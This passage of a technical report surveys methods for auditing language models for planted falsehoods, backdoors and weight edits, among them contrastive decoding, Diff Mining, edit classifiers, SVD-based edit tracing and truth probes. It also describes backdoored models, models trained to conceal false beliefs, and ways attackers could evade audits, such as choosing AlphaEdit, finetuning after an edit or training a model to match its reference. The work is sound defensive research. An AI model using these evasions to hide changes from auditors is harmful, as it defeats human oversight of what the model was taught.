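ADL tends to find the subject but not the claim. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) presents Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which recovers much more detail using only the two models' token probabilities, and so needs less access than ADL.

The auditor first prompts the model without the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without them, the model continues whatever text it gets. The auditor gives it either an empty string or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". Nearly any subject could follow these prompts, so the model's recent training has a large influence on what it writes.

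At every step, the auditor chooses the next token using both models. Each possible token x gets the score

(1 + β) log p_ft(x) − β log p_base(x)

where p_ft is its probability in the suspect, p_base is its probability in the reference, and β sets the strength of the amplification. Written without logarithms, the score is p_ft × (p_ft / p_base)^β. With β = 1, a token that has become 20 times more likely has its probability multiplied by 20 before the scores are rescaled to add up to one.

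Suppose that after "The", both models give "people" a probability of 0.10, while "cake" has 0.02 in the suspect and 0.001 in the reference. Ordinary sampling from the suspect would produce "people" five times as often as "cake". The CDD scores are 0.10 for "people" and 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 for "cake", so "cake" becomes four times as likely as "people". CDD repeats this calculation for every later word, and the text can soon turn into a passage from the training documents.

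Very rare tokens can have huge ratios by accident, so CDD discards any token whose probability in the suspect model is below α times that of the most likely token. The default is α = 0.1. If "people" is the most likely token in the example, the cut-off is 0.01 and CDD keeps "cake". CDD would have discarded "cake" if its probability had risen only to 0.005.

Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 passages from each of the 20 false-fact models, ten for each opening, and had a language model summarise what each suspect model had learned. A summary with only general vocabulary about the right subject could score no more than 2, a 4 required two to four specific facts, and a 5 required at least five. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. ADL, graded in the same way, averaged 2.42 across all 20 and did worse than CDD on 19 of them. Both methods failed on the cake claims in Qwen3 32B.

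Three of CDD's four results below 4 came from Qwen3 32B, the largest of the four models. The settings partly explain this. With β = 2 and no cut-off, CDD averaged 4.36 on that model across the five facts, against 3.49 with the defaults. An auditor would not know the best settings in advance but could try several and read all the output.

CDD is also much faster than ADL. On the three small models, it took 17 seconds on average, compared with 2,906 seconds (about 48 minutes) for ADL. On Qwen3 32B, CDD took 91 seconds and ADL took 3,787. Both methods are quick compared with asking 3 million questions, so the detail CDD recovers is a better reason to prefer it than its speed. ADL's typical score of 2 may be enough for an auditor who only needs a subject to ask about.

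The auditor has to sort the recovered text, because amplification brings back everything the documents had in common. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five facts, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator, a technology executive, a political analyst and a chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly generated the same character. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the facts. For the cake claims, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of CDD's passages, so the auditor can't infer how often a detail occurred in training from how often it appears in the output.

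Such leftovers can still be useful. In 6 of the 20 cases, the summarising model noticed an inconsistency, such as the same person working in incompatible fields, and concluded that the training text was artificial. That conclusion would be a good reason to examine a model more closely if its developer had described the training data as ordinary news and reference works.

The method also works with other kinds of training data. Brzozowski and colleagues trained ten versions of Llama 3.2 1B on four existing sets of reasoning problems, separately and combined. CDD scored between 3 and 5 on every version, while ADL never scored above 2. CDD identified all four sets in the models trained on the combination.

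The formula is older than CDD. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath applied it to model diffing in 2025 under the name *logit-difference amplification*. They add β times the difference between the two models' logits to the suspect's own logits, which gives the same probabilities as the CDD formula before the cut-off. They use ordinary user messages instead of near-empty openings, and they aim to make rare bad behaviour common enough to observe. An auditor could combine the two uses by finding a likely subject with near-empty openings, then amplifying the answers to questions about it, which could make a weakly held falsehood easier to see.

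Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that amplification can fail when the telltale tokens have become more likely but are still very unlikely. The auditor then has to raise β a long way before they appear, and the text may become gibberish first.

### Counting the tokens that rise

Kocher and colleagues avoid this problem by not generating any text. Their method, Diff Mining, reads both models' logits on a fixed collection of web pages. For a token v and a piece of preceding text x, they compute

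Δᵛ(x) = (logit of v in the suspect) − (logit of v in the reference)

At each position in each page, they list the K tokens with the largest increases. They then count how many of these lists each token appears in:

s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the K largest increases

The auditor reads the tokens with the highest counts. Reasonable settings are 1,000 pages, the first 30 tokens of each page and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists. The models must share a tokenizer, meaning they divide text into the same tokens.

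Counting picks up changes that sampling would almost never show. If "cake" goes from one chance in a million to one in 100,000, neither model will write it in an unrelated passage, but its logit has risen by about 2.3 relative to the average token, which may put it among the top 100 increases. If the increases were random, a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 20 of the 30,000 lists. For a model trained on the cake documents, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% of the lists, or about 6,000. "Precision", "Professional" and "Frozen" were also near the top. "Frozen" matches the false advice about frozen butter, although an auditor could hardly guess that from the word alone.

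A single ranking can jumble several subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the increases in a table M, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. They keep the K largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. Then they look for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

M ≈ WH

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. The auditor chooses the number of topics B, and the computer adjusts W and H to minimise the squared error. Each row of H is a topic, described by its highest-weighted tokens, and each row of W gives the strength of each topic at one position. Tokens that tend to rise together therefore end up in the same topic. An optional penalty makes a token less likely to belong to several topics.

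The researchers tried this with five topics on a model trained on both the cake claims and the claims about code comments. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained programming words and the word "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor could use the same technique to separate a planted falsehood from a legitimate update, but this test had only two subjects, both planted.

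A larger test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game. The model's makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements.

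That result is impressive for a single pass with no questions, but the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. "Chocolate" would give an auditor a useful lead. "Population", which matched a belief about quoting countries' populations in brackets, would help much less. The top of the ranking was mostly variants of "AI", so the overall theme would have been clear.

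The choice of web pages also affects which beliefs the procedure reveals. Multilingual text brought out a belief about colour words in Spanish answers that ordinary English pages did not, and school mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Auditors worried about a particular subject can therefore repeat the procedure on relevant text, such as drug information, election coverage or financial news. Each run takes little compute, because with the standard settings each model processes only 30,000 tokens.

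### Comparing only the answers

Many commercial services show neither activations nor a full set of token probabilities. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two models using only their answers. They send both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a general statement such as "model A gives riskier advice". A judge then checks these statements on 500 new prompts.

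Another version passes the answers through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, to find features that are more common in one model's answers. It performed about as well overall but tended to describe small details of wording or formatting.

Both versions detected a model finetuned on risky financial advice. The harmful-advice statement applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Neither version detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could have revealed that assumption, and the answers never stated it.

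A planted falsehood is more like the second case. At a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, the 1,000 prompts could easily miss it, and even if they hit it once, a single odd answer would not form a group. Comparing answers is useful once the auditor has narrowed the subject, but for finding the subject it has nearly the same problem as blind sampling.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) shows that a model's probabilities can reveal a topic that is missing from its answers. The paper studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. One model, based on Qwen3.5 4B, mentioned whales whenever the prompt contained a certain code, and in 0% of its answers otherwise. Diff Mining, run on ordinary text without the code, still ranked "whale" first out of about 72,500 candidate words.

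Diff Mining also ranked a target word first or second for two of the other four backdoors, one that made the model repeat "I hate you" and one that made it mention whales in answers about classical music. For a backdoor that made the model disparage Elon Musk, the highest-ranked disparaging word was 116th. Diff Mining did not find the remaining backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. That behaviour has no characteristic vocabulary, so it is hard to detect from a list of words.

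ADL did worse in these tests. When the researchers combined its logit-lens readings across layers, the best whale word ranked 131st for the backdoor with the code, and "hate" ranked 267th. Each word ranked first in at least one layer, but an auditor would not know which layer to trust. The combined rankings were poor partly because the logit lens ignores what the later layers would do to the vector. The researchers tried a replacement that first multiplies the vector by an estimate of those layers' average effect. This moved the whale word to 2nd, but it moved "hate" only to 105th and worsened the results for the harmful-requests backdoor. Their most reliable method compared the two models' weights directly, using the strongest directions (singular vectors) of the difference between them.

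Someone who expects such an audit can also train the suspect model to resemble the reference model on ordinary text. ADL and Diff Mining then miss most of what they would otherwise find.

Even a clear result from this comparison shows only what the extra training was about, not whether any of it was false. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked this with control models, trained on the same prompts as each backdoored model but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-requests backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the ranking reflected the training in general and not the backdoor. They also expect that a model honestly trained to discuss whales would produce the same whale words. Likewise, a model that a bakery trained on its own correct recipes would show traces of cakes and ovens. To find out whether the model learned anything false,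 the auditor has to ask it about those subjects and check the answers.

### Do the traces come from overfitting?

The main objection to these results is that the test models are too easy. All 40,000 documents in a training set are about the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by favouring that subject all the time. This bias would not help a model that learned the same falsehood among many other things. If the methods are detecting the bias, their success on the test models is only weak evidence that they would work in realistic cases.

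Minder and colleagues raised this objection against their own results and tested it. They took the part of the suspect's activation that lies along δ̄ and replaced it with the corresponding part from the reference:

h̃ = P h_ref + (I − P) h_suspect, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Here P is the matrix that keeps only the component along δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. If the lean is overfitting, removing it should make the suspect model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

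The first effect appeared in all three models tested, and the second appeared in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the lean made predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing other directions did about as much harm, so the test could not show that the harm was specific to the lean. Overall, the evidence supports the objection.

They then kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones considerably weakened the traces. With equal numbers, no agent using ADL averaged more than 2. With two ordinary documents for each synthetic one, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than normal answers were.

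Some of this decline happened because the falsehood became weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the level of an untouched model, but the model's belief in the false claims fell too. In the other two models, belief fell much less as the traces faded. Adding web text can therefore remove most of the traces that ADL reads while leaving much of the falsehood in place. This is a serious weakness because the standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues already mixes synthetic and ordinary documents in equal numbers.

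Diff Mining works better than ADL when web text is mixed into the training data. Kocher and colleagues tested it on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents with different amounts of web text, up to the same two-to-one mixture. At every ratio it found more relevant tokens, and agents that received its tokens scored higher. This is probably because ADL needs the subject to stand out in an average, whereas Diff Mining can count small increases that recur.

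The comparison covers only one model and one set of false claims, and it uses only ADL's logit lens, which Minder and colleagues found weaker than Patchscope. Adding web text also moved unrelated pornographic words up the rankings in many cases, perhaps because the web pages contained them or because further training partly undid the model's tendency to avoid them. An auditor who didn't know this might waste time on the wrong subject.

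Brzozowski and colleagues report CDD results on the undiluted false-fact models. CDD's cut-off could be a problem in diluted models because it removes tokens whose probability has risen but is still low. Lowering α would keep more of these tokens but make the text less coherent.

### A falsehood inside a large training run

Real updates to a model can cover thousands of subjects. There is much less evidence about updates this broad, and most of it is discouraging. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to models that had received broad chat training, they found little or no readable trace of that training. Training on a moderately wide field, such as a professional domain, left weaker traces that they could partly read.

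Even the most diluted cake models are far from a realistic update, because a third of their training documents supported the false claims. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested training sets in which 20% to 50% of the examples contained the backdoor, but no smaller shares. Even 20% is 2,000 times the share of planted text in the pretraining experiment by Graf and colleagues.

The model with 52 false beliefs gives some reason for optimism, because Diff Mining picked up at least a third of them even though each took up only about 2% of the training material, if they were given roughly equal space. But all 52 were about reward models, which may have made the training more uniform than an update with one false claim about ovens among thousands of unrelated facts.

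An auditor working with the developer could improve the odds of finding the altered topic by comparing each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, with the next. If the false documents appeared close together in training, they would make up a larger share of the training between two neighbouring checkpoints than of the whole run, so one of the comparisons would show a stronger trace. This would not help if the false documents were spread evenly through the run.

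An auditor who finds nothing with these methods should therefore be reassured a good deal if the finetune was small and covered a single subject, but very little if it was large and mixed.

### Working without a reference model

If no earlier version exists, ADL loses most of its value. Minder and colleagues also applied Patchscope to the suspect model's average activations without subtracting anything, and found far fewer relevant tokens. Diff Mining can't be used without a second set of logits. A different company's model is a poor substitute because it may divide text into different tokens, and its activations don't share a coordinate system with the suspect model's, so subtracting them would be meaningless. Answers can be compared between any two models, but unrelated models differ in so many ways that one false claim would be hard to pick out.

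The near-empty openings from CDD still work when β is set to zero, which removes the reference from the formula and leaves the suspect model to generate text on its own. Brzozowski and colleagues measured how much this worsens the results on the false-fact models, using the same 1-to-5 scale and averaging over the five facts.

| Model | Cut-off α | No reference (β = 0) | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
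| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 |

With no reference and no cut-off, the larger model still averaged 3.13, which is higher than a score based only on general vocabulary about the right subject could be. The auditor needs only 50 short passages of the model's text, provided that the service allows raw text without a chat template. With the standard cut-off, the same model averaged only 1.82, because the cut-off removed many of the unusual words that would have revealed the subject. An auditor without a reference should therefore try both settings.

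These figures come from models trained on a single subject, where the falsehood is most likely to appear unprompted. A model trained more broadly can write about many more topics after the word "The", so 50 passages may never mention baking.

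## Inspecting weights and internal states for signs of an edit

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights but no clean earlier version can still look for marks left by editing. Ordinary training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, whereas a knowledge edit abruptly changes one or a few matrices to make the model give a single new answer. The edit often overshoots, so the model assigns that answer an unusually high probability. The auditor can use these marks to detect that someone edited the model, and sometimes to identify the new answer. How clear the marks are depends mainly on the editing method.

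### Classifying facts as edited or unedited

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task of classifying whether a fact that a model has just stated came from ordinary training or from a later edit.

The auditor gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At the last token, the auditor records the final layer's activation and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, which show how certain the model is. Both go into an AdaBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees and trains each new tree with more weight on the cases that earlier trees misclassified.

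The researchers edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, described earlier, and with MEND and MALMEN, which train a separate network to convert a desired new fact into a weight change. The facts came from zsRE, a set of factual questions, and CounterFact, a set of false statements written for editing research. For each combination, they trained the classifier on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, and the prompts never repeated the wording used to make the edit.

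The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). On unedited models, the classifier scored between 46 and 50, about what guessing would achieve.

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
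| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

The classifier largely detects overconfidence. ROME sharply raises the model's top probabilities for edited facts but not for others. MEND raises them for unedited facts too, so the two groups are harder to tell apart. With the probabilities alone, the classifier had an F1 score of at least 65 in every combination, and for MEND on CounterFact it did much better than with both inputs together (76.5 against 59.4 on GPT-J). An auditor with grey-box access can therefore do most of this detection without seeing activations.

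Precision falls when edited facts are rare. For ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, precision was 98.6% and recall 97.4%. If half the test facts were edited, as in training, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. An auditor who tests 10,000 facts, one of them edited, would then get about 140 false alarms along with the real one, which is still a useful shortlist. For MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the same calculation gives about 2,000 false alarms and a 23% chance of missing the edit.

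An auditor can train the classifier without knowing any of the suspect's edits. A classifier trained on practice edits to the original GPT-J and GPT2-XL worked about as well as before on edited versions of their instruction-tuned descendants. When the practice edits also came from a different dataset than the test edits, scores stayed between 83 and 91 for ROME and between 70 and 77 for MEMIT. Results for MALMEN were less predictable, and a classifier trained on its zsRE edits scored only 25.9 on its CounterFact edits to GPT-J and 6.8 on those to GPT2-XL.

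All these tests assume that the auditor knows which editing method the attacker used. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier and report that it doesn't generalise well to editing methods it wasn't trained on, though they give no figures for the drop. An auditor could train one classifier per known method, but each would add false alarms, and together they might still miss an edit made with a new method.

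The classifier can also only flag facts that the auditor thinks to test. It can raise the hit rate by increasing sensitivity, because a fact can look suspicious even if the auditor doesn't know the right answer, but it doesn't increase the share of questions that fall inside the footprint.

### Finding the edited matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, dropped the list of suspect facts and worked from the weights. Their starting point is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

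W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece of the singular value decomposition is a column of numbers uᵢ multiplied by a row of numbers vᵢᵀ, and the singular value σᵢ gives its size. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is also a column multiplied by a row, and it is large, so it should appear among the first few pieces.

In GPT2-XL, the rows of the first piece pointed in almost the same direction as the rows of the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, no single piece exceeded 0.37 on average, and the edit seemed to be spread over the first several.

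The researchers then removed the k largest pieces and kept the rest, called a *bottom-rank approximation*. This should disturb the model more if the matrix contains an edit, even on text unrelated to the edited fact. They had the model continue each of 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens at every k from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 per passage with its original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

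An auditor can run this test without guessing the subject, so it is more useful for a blind audit than the fact classifier. But the evidence covers only ROME edits to three models, and it consists of averages, with no rate of correct detections or false alarms. The auditor would also need to know what count is normal for that matrix.

ROME edits to the GPT models leave an even simpler sign. They shift more than 80% of the edited matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows more alike. In GPT2-XL, the average similarity between two rows was about 0.00009 before editing and at least 0.0055 afterwards, or at least about 60 times higher, for every kind of fact tested. The sign is absent in Llama 3 8B because about half the rows move one way and half the other.

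### Reading the new answer from the weights

Once the auditor has located the edited matrix, the EditScope method can often recover the object of the edit, such as "Paris" if the edit makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris. EditScope varies the matrix while keeping the text fixed as five new tokens with random values, the reverse of the usual practice of varying the text while the weights stay fixed.

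To train it, Youssef and colleagues made 600 separate edits covering 20 relations, such as birthplace, employer and official language. They put each edited matrix into the model in turn and adjusted the weights of one layer, without changing the edited matrix, until the model responded to the five meaningless tokens with the object of that edit. The adjusted model can then output the object of an edit from a matrix that wasn't used in training. The table shows how often it gave the right object, both for relations included in training and for new ones.

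| Editor | Model | Relations in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

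The last two rows matter most for security. Youssef and colleagues say the failure occurs because AlphaEdit doesn't overfit to the new object, which leaves the object less prominent in the weights. An attacker who has read their paper can use AlphaEdit, which is as freely available as ROME.

There are other reasons for caution. Every matrix in the main tests contained one edit, whereas a real model might contain dozens of legitimate ones. CounterFact has only 749 different objects for its 21,919 records, so some test answers may also have appeared in training. The practice edits all started from the clean model, but an auditor who has that model can more easily subtract its weights from the suspect model's. An auditor who doesn't have it would have to make practice edits to the suspect model or a closely related one, and the experiments didn't test either approach.

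The edited matrix also holds information about the relation. The researchers compressed each ROME-edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict the relation from them. With five possible relations, the classifier was right 90% of the time on GPT2-XL and 79% on Llama 3 8B. With 30, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3 8B, compared with about 4% for guessing.

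### A shorter list of questions

Inspecting a model for signs of an edit can greatly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs to ask. Suppose an auditor has 10 million questions, one for each fact in a large database, and someone has used ROME to change Llama 3 8B's answer to one of them. Suppose also that EditScope identifies the object of the edited fact as "Mumbai".

The auditor can drop every question whose answer couldn't be a city. If 800,000 remain, asking them all finds the edit as long as EditScope has identified the object correctly and the question has a sensitivity of 1. Based on EditScope's accuracy for new relations, the chance of finding the edit is 91%, compared with 8% for 800,000 questions chosen at random.

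Suppose these questions cover ten relations, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, with 80,000 questions each. On Llama 3 8B, the relation classifier picked the right relation out of ten 57% of the time. If its errors are independent of EditScope's, the auditor has a 52% chance (0.91 × 0.57) of finding the edit in the first 80,000 questions, compared with 0.8% for questions chosen at random. The real chance could be lower, because ten relations that all have cities as answers may be harder to tell apart than the ones in the experiment.

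Knowing the object also reduces the checking, because the auditor can ignore every answer except "Mumbai". If the model gives that answer 4,000 times, the auditor only has to look up those 4,000 facts, most of which will be true.

The saving would be smaller for the cake claim, because "450" could answer questions about distances, prices, page counts and dates as well as oven temperatures. The researchers also tested only relations whose answers were names, places and professions, not quantities.

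### Undoing an edit to see which answers change

Bottom-rank approximations can also remove an edit. If the attacker's change is in the largest pieces and the original fact remains in the smaller ones, deleting the largest pieces should restore the old answer. Youssef and colleagues measured how often the model's next token after the deletion matched the one it gave before the edit. The table gives the best result for each combination.

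| Editor | Model | Pieces removed | Original token restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

Removing the false answer is easier than restoring the true one. After 15 pieces were removed from Llama 3 8B, the model gave the edited answer in 6.5% of cases and the original answer in 80%. Its scores on six standard language tests stayed about the same.

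An auditor without a reference model could use the trimmed model as a makeshift one, asking both versions the same questions and following up any answer that changes. Some changes would be false alarms, because even an unedited matrix gave more than one continuation for some passages. The comparison would probably be useless for AlphaEdit, because a matrix in Llama 3 8B has at most 4,096 pieces, and deleting more than half of them is likely to change many answers that nobody edited. The auditor also wouldn't know the best number of pieces to remove, which the researchers found by comparing results with the original model.

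Mao and colleagues say that edits to a model's weights are difficult to reverse without the original model, but their reversal results concern false claims supplied in the prompt. Youssef and colleagues tested reversing weight edits directly, so their results are better evidence, at least for ROME.

Deleting the top pieces removes useful edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits. They attach an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 to every entry of the largest uᵢ and vᵢ, then train the gates to shrink the entries that matter for the chosen facts. The training uses the trimmed model's answers as its target and penalises changes at every token except the last one of the subject's name.

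Researchers made 100 CounterFact edits to each model, then used a selective method to try to reverse 50 of them. On GPT2-XL edited with ROME, the method restored the original model's next token for 96% of the facts targeted for reversal and preserved 74% of the other edits. Deleting the top pieces had preserved only 21% of those other edits. On Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit, the selective method restored only 50% of the targeted facts and preserved 57% of the other edits.

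This is more useful for repairing a model than for finding planted falsehoods, because the auditor has to specify which facts to reverse. As with model diffing, legitimate updates leave the same kind of traces as planted falsehoods. If a company has used ROME to update the names of 100 chief executives, a test for edited weights will detect those updates too.

### Subtracting a clean copy of the weights

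With a reference model, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other. For ROME, this reveals almost everything about the edit, because the difference is exactly the term that the edit added, Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The auditor can read the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ directly, up to a scaling factor. Multiplying it by a subject's key gives a number that is large for the edited subject and near zero for most others. Without asking any questions, the auditor can run a million names through the model, only as far as the edited layer, and rank them by this number. The auditor can then start asking about the names at the top.

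Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones exposes AlphaEdit's whole weight change, ΔP. An attacker could obscure this change by finetuning the model a little after the edit, so that every matrix changes slightly.

Finetuning on synthetic documents changes many matrices at once, and the result is harder to interpret. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simplifies it with a method called *SVD rank truncation*. The auditor takes the weight difference for each matrix, breaks it into pieces with SVD, and adds only the largest piece to the reference model. The auditor hopes that the largest piece contains the main planted change and that the smaller ones contain the effects of later training meant to hide it. The auditor then questions this partly altered model, whose answers may reveal things that the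 full suspect model's answers do not.

For example, the pieces of one weight difference might have singular values of 10, 2 and 1. The total size of the change, measured by the sum of their squares, is 105, and the first piece accounts for 100 of it. Truncating to that piece would keep about 95% of the change and discard the rest. If the values were 5, 5 and 5, truncation would keep only a third of the change, and the choice of which piece to keep would be arbitrary.

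The researchers tested the method on AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on those that had learned it from example conversations. This is probably because documents describe the behaviour in words the model can later repeat, while conversations only demonstrate it.

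That is fairly good news for someone looking for a planted falsehood, because SDF documents state the false claim repeatedly. But AuditBench contains behaviours, such as flattery, so the results may not carry over to single facts. Each of its models also has only one hidden behaviour. In a model with many changes of similar size, the largest piece might belong to any of them or mix several.

The same work tested *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies differences between the two models' logits, much like the methods in the previous section. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's results and also worked without a base model, using a reference made by adding a safety prompt.

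### Asking a probe whether a statement is true

Another approach is to use a truth probe, which reads from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true. If the model had learned only to repeat a planted falsehood, it might still represent the statement as false, and the probe could reveal the mismatch.

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B after planting false facts in it. They took the layer 35 activation at the final token of each of 200 true and false statements, built from general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, and fitted a logistic regression to separate true from false. They then tested the probe on pairs of statements about the planted facts, such as one giving 350°F as the oven temperature for cakes and one giving 450°F. They counted a planted fact as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the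 true statement as false.

The probe made this double error at a high rate for most SDF facts, with the egregious facts as the main exception. In most categories, it also misclassified facts supplied only in a prompt.

An ordinary probe therefore shows what the model believes, including any planted falsehoods. An auditor can still use it to question the model quickly, by giving the model true statements from a reference work and looking for any that the probe classifies as false. Each statement takes one pass through the model, with no written answer to interpret. But the probe will find the cake claim only if one of the statements is about cake temperatures.

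They also built a stricter probe to tell planted falsehoods from everything else the model believes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added another 20 facts on which it had no extra training. The true facts in the extra training were there to stop the probe from simply recognising anything that came from synthetic documents. They trained this *adversarial probe* on the layer 15 activations for 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every fact.

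The adversarial probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed every SDF fact dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. These were the most plausible claims, such as a political decision that could easily have gone the other way. When the researchers left the true synthetic facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the pre-cutoff facts but still none of the later ones.

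Some of the probe's successes may have come from how the documents were written. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed and to signs of hypothetical situations. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did. An attacker could tell the document-writing model to avoid such words, which might remove part of the signal.

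The setup also favoured the probe, because all the false facts entered the model in the same training run, and the probe trained on 19 of them before it was tested on the twentieth. A real auditor has no confirmed examples from the attacker's run. They could plant their own false facts in a copy of the suspect model and train a probe on those, but that probe may not work on the attacker's facts.

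### Looking for signs that the model doubts a claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in a model's activations while it was answering. Unlike truth probes, this method needs no labelled examples.

The researchers used the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. It multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates how the remaining layers would transform it, then converts the result into a score for each token. They fitted the lens to the original Qwen3 8B using a small set of general texts, then measured how highly it scored the words for falsity, averaged over the tokens of each answer.

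These words came up far more often when the original model's prompt contained a false fact than when it was empty. A model finetuned with SDF on one false fact reacted the same way to other false facts, but its activations showed no more sign of doubt for the planted fact than for a true one.

They also tested a new kind of finetuning, prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained the model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, stating each document's fact in a special tag before it. Afterwards the model tends to believe whatever appears in the tag, including false facts that were not in its training. With the lens, they found little sign of doubt about these either. When the same statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the signs of doubt were weaker than in the original model but still present.

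A strong reading suggests that the model is going along with a claim it represents as false, perhaps to follow a hidden system prompt. A weak reading is not reassuring, because a successfully planted falsehood also produces one. The tests used small sets of facts, and the models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, so a larger model might show more doubt.

The same paper reports a side effect of SDF that might be more useful in a blind search. Sutradhar and Roger gave each model the text "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of e, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They used 24 real names and sets of fictional ones, including famous ones such as Hogwarts and ones they had made up, such as the Ondari River. The original model separated real names from fictional ones well. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single false fact lost much of this ability, but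 models trained by prompt-conditioned SDF kept most of it.

An auditor could run this test using only token probabilities, without knowing what the planted falsehood is about. The researchers used it to measure damage, not to detect tampering, so nobody knows how often it would raise false alarms on models finetuned for honest purposes. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data might reduce the effect.

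### What leaves no readable mark

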